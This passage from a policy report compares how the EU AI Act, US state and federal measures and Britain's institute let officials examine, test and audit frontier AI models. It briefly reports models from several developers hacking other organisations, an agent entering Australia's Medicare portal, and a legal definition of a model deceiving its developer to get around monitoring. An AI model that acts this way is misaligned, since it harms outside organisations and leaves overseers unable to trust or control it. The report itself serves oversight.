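The Act is stricter about some products. Under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. This covers some products that a developer builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms, where the Act already requires an outside assessment. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies, the kind of organisation that certified PIP's implants. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission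 assigns the work, whereas PIP chose its own notified body.

### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' obligations did. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether developers comply. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may answer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.

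Article 91 covers only the developer. It doesn't oblige a cloud company to say how much computing power a training run used, or an outside evaluator to hand over a report the developer suppressed.

To test a model itself, the AI Office first has to consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* then allows an evaluation on either of two grounds:

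1. The AI Office wants to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, and the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
2. The AI Office wants to investigate an EU-wide systemic risk from a model that the Act classes as having systemic risk.

Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers to health, safety or society from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that should cover any frontier model.

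The AI Office has to try documents first only when it relies on the compliance ground. The systemic-risk ground applies "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but doesn't require one. Neither ground requires the AI Office to suspect that the developer has broken the law.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet when there is a specific concern. They are harder to meet for random back-checks like those in Gujarat, because the Commission has to give reasons each time it requests access. For a random check, it would have to argue that a frontier model's abilities are reason enough to investigate, even if nothing had gone wrong.

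The Commission's powers before a release are less clear. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from development. The Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own tests, so the Commission's powers over such incidents could depend on how the courts reconcile the two articles.

### Access, tests and experts

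Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the connections by which other software uses a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets the Commission request access to:

- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- its internal state, which evaluators may inspect and change while they interact with it;
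- everything the developer's own employees can reach, and possibly more.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission may set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The developer also must not impose other limits that materially impede the work. As written, the rules allow deeper access than METR has at Anthropic, where its team can't see the models' architecture.

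The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could learn from the logs what to hide, a problem that reading rooms and controlled connections do not solve.

The Commission's power to order tests is less complete. It can run its own tests, but Articles 91 to 93 don't expressly let it order a developer to run a particular experiment and report the result. It could perhaps demand the result as "additional information" under Article 91, but the developer could reply that the phrase covers only information it already has. The gap matters for tests that need a lot of computing power, because the implementing regulation doesn't specify who pays for the computing.

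The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary public procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months.

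Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work, including those at METR and Apollo Research, which both have agreements with developers. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the same expert before, presumably because an evaluator can come to depend on a government client too.

Developers can object to an expert's appointment but can't veto it. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks the required qualifications or independence. It may also end it if the expert's circumstances change or there is a lapse in security. OpenAI's voluntary agreements, by contrast, often let the company approve individual members of an evaluator's team.

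### Whether officials may enter the building

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't give the Commission power to enter a developer's premises, question its staff or order it to preserve records. When the Commission examines a model itself, it therefore has no equivalent of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

Amendments in 2026 added inspection powers over certain products. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows officials to enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

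These powers cover AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI in the largest online platforms. ChatGPT is covered because OpenAI makes both the product and the underlying model. The AI Office could enter an OpenAI office in Dublin to check whether ChatGPT complies with the Act's rules for AI systems, but not solely to find out how OpenAI had tested the model.

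The two kinds of investigation may be hard to keep separate. Article 75a lets the AI Office use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act, so it might use a document found during a product inspection in a case about the model. A developer would probably object that officials had used one power to get around the limits of another. A bigger obstacle is that the right of entry stops at the EU's borders, and American developers do much of their training and testing in the United States. Remote inspections may give officials access to some records of that work.

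#### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. For platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, it gives the Commission most of the investigative powers missing from the AI Act's articles on models.

| Power | Models, under the AI Act | Developers' products, under Article 75a | Largest platforms, under the DSA |
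|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the technology | Yes, including weights | Yes | Yes, including algorithms |
| Enter premises | Not provided | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Question staff | Not provided | Yes, during inspections | Yes |
| Order the company to preserve records | Not provided | Yes | Yes |

The DSA also lets the Commission seek information from other people and businesses that may know about a suspected breach. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, twice the maximum for a developer of general-purpose models (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

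Officials can question a social network's engineers about an algorithm that ranks videos, but strangely they can't insist on questioning an AI developer's engineers about a model that attacks other companies. The AI Act's access rules partly make up for this, because a regulator with the weights can test the model itself. But the rules can't help the regulator check claims about conduct, such as whether a developer dropped a test after seeing the result.

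Employees can still come forward, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Those protections may do little for someone who works in California. Whistleblowing also depends on employees knowing that something is wrong, whereas an official could detect a problem by combining several people's answers.

The DSA is weaker than the AI Act on auditor independence. It requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year but lets them choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate models on its behalf.

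### Fines and stopping a release

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's relevant rules;
- ignores a request for information, or gives a false or incomplete answer;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
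- refuses access for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. That limit isn't in Article 101. The Act sets those amounts elsewhere, for giving false information to national authorities and notified bodies.

For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. In the example of the developer that could gain $40 million by shading a report, a fine that size would make shading unprofitable once the chance of detection rose above about 7%. But the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, so if a developer's turnover tripled in a year, the maximum would be only 1% of its current turnover. Because a fine requires intent or negligence, developers needn't fear one each time a careful test turns out to be wrong.

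A single fine may not end a refusal, because a developer might prefer to pay if access would reveal something more damaging than the fine. Daily penalties that continue until the company complies would work better, and the DSA provides for them. It is doubtful whether the Commission could impose them under Article 101 of the AI Act, which mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount but includes only fines in its list of powers.

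*Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, a developer that does not comply can be fined. Before requesting specific measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The burden of showing that concern therefore falls on the Commission, as it would if it had only the power to inspect. The Commission can also make a developer's own promises legally binding.

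The article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, or try to restrict the model, but it has no equally direct way to tell the developer to do a missing risk assessment.

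The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that might lead to a fine. The Commission can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and initial evidence of an infringement. Because of the second condition, it couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

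This power is the strongest in the EU's rules, but it has one of the weaker legal foundations and could be challenged in court, where the question is still undecided. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a developer could argue that blocking a release is much more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models.

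### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, explains that the demand for independent evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Following it is a recognised way for developers to show that they meet the Act's obligations, but it isn't conclusive proof.

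A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter promises to have qualified independent evaluators test its systemic-risk models, as well as testing them itself. It reports any results to the AI Office in a model report, or explains why it has none. The code also recommends regular outside reviews of security.

There are two exceptions to the promise on outside evaluation:

- The new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.
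- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are understandable. Repeating every outside test after a small update would waste scarce expertise, and a developer can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similarly safe, so its self-assessment can decide whether an outside assessment takes place. If it has overlooked a new danger, it may conclude in good faith that no outside assessment is needed. The AI Office could ask for the reasoning behind each use of an exception, which would take much less work than testing the model again.

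The code is also vague about what evaluators should receive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that the "appropriate" access required by the code may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The paper matches these standards to its three access levels, which run from black-box access with little information to white-box access with full test reports. If that reading is right, a developer could satisfy the code by giving evaluators far shallower access than the Commission can demand for itself.

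By September 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *AI Audits*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment on outside evaluators. In May 2026, when Christoph published his analysis, Meta was still the most prominent developer that had not signed the code. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

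Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests and have to explain themselves in more detail. This is a sensible reward as long as it affects only how often the Commission asks questions. The Commission still needs evidence that signatories have done what they promised.

### The first use of the powers

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on developers' cooperation. The European Commission says that developers gave the office information during the preceding year and held technical discussions with it about reducing risks. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that requests for information and, where necessary,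 access to models would become mandatory in August.

The Commission began using the new rules within weeks:

- On 31 July it published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which explains how companies that build products on somebody else's model can report a suspected breach.
- On 2 August its enforcement powers took effect.
- On 10 August the implementing regulation entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.
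- By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls these requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. They followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had hacked other organisations. The Commission asked about safety and security, how the companies trained their models and, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, copyright.

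By sending requests to many companies at once, the Commission can compare the answers, and no company can read a request as an accusation. Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office begin by asking all the code's signatories how they were meeting their commitments, partly because routine questions would reveal gaps before they became accepted practice.

The answers are still self-assessments, however. The requests discourage lying, because a false answer can now lead to a fine, but they don't make detection much more likely unless officials compare the answers with original records or test the models. The requests can help the Commission begin such checks, because an answer that leaves it unable to judge compliance meets a condition for evaluating the model under Article 92. An incomplete answer may also justify a fine.

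### Trade secrets and stolen weights

The Commission consulted on a draft of the implementing regulation in April 2026. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, called for significant improvements in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft for providing "much-needed legal certainty".

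The rules protecting trade secrets are fairly strong. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone who applies the Act should protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and Article 78 makes this binding. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation applies these duties to outside experts and requires the Commission to assess their security before appointing them.

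A company's secrets could also leak through a case against a competitor, because a developer facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, and some of it may come from another company. The full documents therefore go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not be employed by the accused developer or show it what they read. If one of these advisers takes a job with the developer or with another company in the same markets within three years of the investigation, both the adviser and the developer must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the advisers too.

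Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can also hinder transparency by wrongly claiming that basic facts about a system are proprietary. In fining proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify each confidentiality claim and provide a version of the document that others may read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company that objects to a planned disclosure has a week to say so.

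*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a general pattern in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. This answers the objection to showing secrets to a regulator, but it does little to inform the public. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluation findings, so customers might never learn that a model had done badly.

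Weights are a harder case than documents, because anyone who copies them has the whole model. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to request access to weights but doesn't explicitly require developers to hand over a copy. Under the safest reading, evaluators should work on the developer's own servers whenever the test allows it.

The power to switch off logging makes theft harder to detect, since the same logs record what an evaluator examines and what a thief does. The regulation limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, but doesn't explain how to weigh those needs against the risk of theft. An organisation that both sides trust could keep the log and open it only if somebody suspected a theft. Without such an arrangement, developers can reasonably complain about that risk.

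### Self-incrimination

A developer may have to hand over records that prove it broke the law. EU courts have dealt with this problem for decades in competition cases. In *Orkem* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company provide documents and factual information, even if these helped to establish its guilt, but could not make it give answers that admitted the infringement.

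The courts would probably apply the same rule to the AI Act because its information requests are similar. The Commission could then demand the log of every hacking exercise and ask when each one took place, but it couldn't require the developer to answer "Why did you conceal the six successful attacks?" This limit would matter little to a regulator that has the logs, but more to one that depends on the company's explanations.

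Individuals have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), an insider trading case, the Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if their answers could lead to punitive penalties against them. The Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models fall on companies, so an engineer would usually have little to fear from the Commission itself. She might still fear prosecution under national law, or her employer's reaction.

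### Delay

Under the AI Act, a developer can release a model without waiting for the result of an examination, so examinations need not cause the delays to useful products that developers worry about. Only a restriction under Article 93 or an interim measure would keep a model off the market.

The drawback of that speed is that the Commission may finish its work too late. The table shows an invented timetable for an evaluation on the compliance ground. Only the testing period has a basis in practice, since it matches the 20 working days described in the Code of Practice as appropriate for most evaluations.

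| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Developer answers an information request | 30 |
| Commission studies the answer and finds it insufficient | 14 |
| AI Office consults the Board, and the Commission requests access | 14 |
| Developer provides access | 14 |
| Evaluators test the model | 28 |
| Evaluators write up the results | 14 |
| Total | 114 |

Developers have recently released major models about every 110 days, so the next model might be on sale before the report on the last one was ready. If the AI Office acted on the ground of systemic risk, it could skip the first two steps and finish in 70 days, but customers would have been using the model all that time.

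A fine would take longer. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages, to the Commission's preliminary findings. If fined, it can go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. These rules keep a developer from escaping a fine by stalling, but they don't improve safety in the meantime.

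Experience with the DSA suggests that the wait could be long. The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. A frontier model released at the start of such a case would probably be obsolete by the end.

Developers have to notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so it could use the months of training to choose experts, prepare secret exercises and agree on how to provide access. It could then start testing as soon as the model was ready. Whether it could insist on testing before the release depends on how the courts read the Act's exemption for development work.

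## Audit laws and voluntary access in the United States and Britain

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model whether or not the developer agrees. American and British officials mostly depend on private auditors, published reports and the developer's consent.

### Safety laws in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and earn more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise its risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

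According to *AI Audits*, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but an amendment removed the requirement in September 2025. New York's legislators also dropped annual audits from the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Officials in both states therefore start with the developer's own account. If an attorney general suspects that a published statement is false, she can sue, and the court can then make the company hand over internal records. But she first needs grounds for suspicion, which a misleading safety report may not provide.

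Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026 and kept the audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. The incident deadlines in the table come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

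| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The incident deadlines cover less than they seem to. In Illinois, an incident generally counts only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The 72-hour deadline probably wouldn't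 have applied to the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in this way.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and, according to Capitol News Illinois, said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

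#### What the auditor examines

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's main section. Under that section, the developer must follow its own safety framework, publish the required reports and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

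The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address but lets the developer set the thresholds. Suppose a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards if a model solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises, and the model solves 9. The auditor could confirm that the developer had kept its promise, even if 30 was a reckless threshold. But if the developer had reported 3 successes instead of 9, the auditor should treat the false figure as a possible violation.

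The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Protecting secrets is reasonable, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to show later how she reached her conclusion. The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and proprietary information responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others.

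The Act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that she needs to rerun some tests to check whether the developer reported them truthfully. A developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only records. Lawmakers could have avoided this dispute by listing the model among the things an auditor may examine.

#### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers owning shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a joint business like the one Accenture has with Anthropic.

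In some ways these rules are weaker than the old ones that failed in Gujarat. The Illinois Act requires auditors to have competence and technical experience, but it does not require certification or rotation, as Gujarat did. It also does not require anyone to back-check the auditor's work.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask to see the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The officials who enforce the law may therefore see no more of the report than the public does.

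Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some of these reports, perhaps through voluntary disclosure or a lawsuit, but the exemption doesn't give officials a right to them. *AI Audits* notes that an earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have given the attorney general the unredacted version. Restoring that provision would be the simplest way to improve the law, since the state already has rules for keeping such reports confidential.

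#### What happens after a refusal or a bad report

If a developer doesn't have the audit done, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act doesn't list withholding material from the auditor as a separate violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that the developer hadn't allowed the required audit. The auditor must describe the information she reviewed, which should help readers notice if something important was missing.

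A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The developer in the earlier example, which gained $40 million by shading a report, would still be $39 million ahead after a single penalty of that size, even if detection were certain. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might cost more still, but the fines alone are too small to deter a large developer.

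A bad audit doesn't stop a release either. From January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and doesn't let the state examine the developer's models. Failing to file one can cost $1,000 a day.

The reports could still be useful. Each must describe material deviations from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. If several developers publish such reports every year, readers will be able to compare them, and a report that is vaguer than a competitor's would look suspicious.

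### California prepares for audits it doesn't require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors the agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The law states that no developer has to hire one, and a California State Senate press release calls the arrangement voluntary.

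An early draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a strong reason to take part. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This was a good change, because the presumption would have made even a lenient auditor's certificate valuable. But the change also gives developers less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

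The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of companies' compliance with California's AI laws must register. Auditors can't check their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in its subject at the company within the previous year.

The rules on auditors joining a company they have audited are weaker than those on auditors who previously worked there. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company days later.

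AB 1405 requires the auditor to give her report to the company, not the state. She must list any gaps in the evidence or access she received and keep her supporting documents for ten years. The agency can investigate her if it receives a complaint, and can remove her from the registry after giving her a chance to respond.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regularly inspects financial auditors, but AB 1405 relies on complaints. A company that received an undeserved pass won't complain, so California would have to hear from a rival, a customer or one of the auditor's employees. The law protects employees who report misconduct, but regular inspections would be more reliable.

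Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether California should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Setting standards before requiring audits makes sense, but until audits are mandatory, a California developer can avoid a strict auditor by not hiring one at all.

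### Federal agreements, promises and investigations

#### Testing by agreement

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, comes closest to direct examination. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers that a private auditor may not have.

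CAISI's testers see what the developer has agreed to show them, which may be much more than the public sees. But CAISI isn't a regulator. It can't fine a developer for withholding a log, and it would have no power of its own to demand access to the next model if a developer stopped cooperating.

The federal government has compelled developers to report before. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to order them to report on large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A duty created quickly by executive order can be removed just as quickly by the next president.

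#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

The promised checks resemble the financial audits of listed companies, but no law requires them and no public board inspects the auditors. An outside auditor might learn a great deal under the accord, but officials have no right to read the full report. The accord itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

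#### The Federal Trade Commission

A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a developer that misled customers about its safety tests. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

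The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can therefore see records that a developer would not have shown CAISI voluntarily. It must keep trade secrets confidential.

An investigation is still a poor substitute for regular examination, because FTC lawyers look for violations of consumer law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer deceived no one. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can negotiate an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. These orders can be severe, as in 2021, when the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures.

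#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law, but it gives nobody access to a model until it passes. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. Support from both parties improves its chances of passing.

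Illinois will let developers follow a federal testing law instead of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Congress could still override the Illinois law, and developers that dislike complying with several states' laws would have good reason to ask it to.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress or a state legislature could give a regulator much stronger powers, but the U.S. Constitution limits how officials could use them. None of the leading cases concerns frontier AI, so the following analysis applies older principles to a new industry.

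#### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and heating business refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner, but added that an inspector could get a warrant without suspecting a violation, by showing that the business had been chosen for inspection under a neutral plan.

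That would suit a regulator that wanted to inspect a random sample of developers, like the back-checkers in Gujarat. A judge would need to see that officials weren't singling out a company they disliked. This check would also help answer the objection, which Brundage and colleagues raise, that government inspectors might investigate companies for political reasons.

Some industries get less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, the Court allowed inspections without a warrant in a closely regulated business if three conditions hold:

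- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work;
- the law limits inspectors' discretion enough to take the place of a warrant.

Developers could cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. A regulator could answer that the Court excluded hotels partly because they don't inherently pose a significant risk to public welfare, which is harder to say about a model with dangerous hacking skills. But frontier AI lacks the four industries' long history of regulation, so a careful legislature would provide for warrants.

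Demands for documents are easier to justify. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency with legal authority may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be relevant and reasonably specific, and the company must be able to challenge it before facing punishment. A law could therefore let a regulator demand raw test logs from every developer without suspecting any of them of a violation.

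#### Trade secrets

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish its safety data and use it when considering competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so disclosing them can be a taking.

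Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. When it submitted data later, it knew that the agency might disclose the data and chose to seek approval for its pesticides anyway. A legislature that wants to publish some of the evidence about AI models should therefore say so before developers submit it.

Developers might rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A frontier model seems closer to a pesticide, though a developer would dispute that if nobody had shown its model to be dangerous.

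These cases are a bigger obstacle to publication than to inspection, because posting a model's design online might destroy the value of a company's secrets, while reading them in confidence doesn't. The government could still face a claim if its staff leaked the secrets, which is another reason to inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's servers.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it declined to apply that lenient test to notices about abortion, a controversial subject.

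*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) bears more directly on safety evidence. California had required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to give the reports to the attorney general on request. A federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses give opinions about potentially harmful content. The state's promise to keep the reports confidential did not change the result.

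A developer could use the same argument against a law requiring it to write a catastrophic risk assessment. The state could reply that the danger of a cyberattack is a more factual matter than whether a video harms a child, and that its law doesn't push companies to censor lawful speech. Both replies are good, but judges might not accept them.

Direct examination largely avoids this difficulty, because a regulator that collects existing logs and runs its own tests doesn't need the developer to express an opinion. American lawmakers have mostly required developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, perhaps because these seem less intrusive than an inspection. Under the First Amendment, though, requiring a company to write an opinion can be harder to defend than requiring it to hand over a file.

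### Britain's institute

Britain has few comparable constitutional obstacles, because Parliament can give officials any of these powers by law. It hasn't done so for frontier models. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it a right to test anything.

If a developer agrees, the institute can test a model before release, try to defeat its safeguards and use a version without some of the usual filters. It used such a version of GPT-6 Astra, which is how it found the model's supply chain attacks. Its staff can see unpublished results and discuss them with the developer, while the public sees what the institute later publishes.

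If a developer refused, the institute could still test the version sold to the public, or download the model if the developer had released the weights. It couldn't demand an unreleased model, a version without filters, the developer's raw logs or an explanation. It also couldn't fine the developer or delay the release.

Developers could realistically refuse to give regulators voluntary access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers supported government testing of their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer it examined that had given Britain's AI Safety Institute such access. The institute had no legal power to compel the others to do the same, although cooperation later improved a great deal.

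British law gives other regulators more power. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information from online platforms, question their staff and enter their premises. It can also require a report by an outside expert at the platform's expense, and it either appoints the expert or approves the platform's choice. Financial regulators have used similar reviews for years. A frontier AI law could copy this arrangement, which uses private expertise without leaving the company free to pick a lenient examiner.

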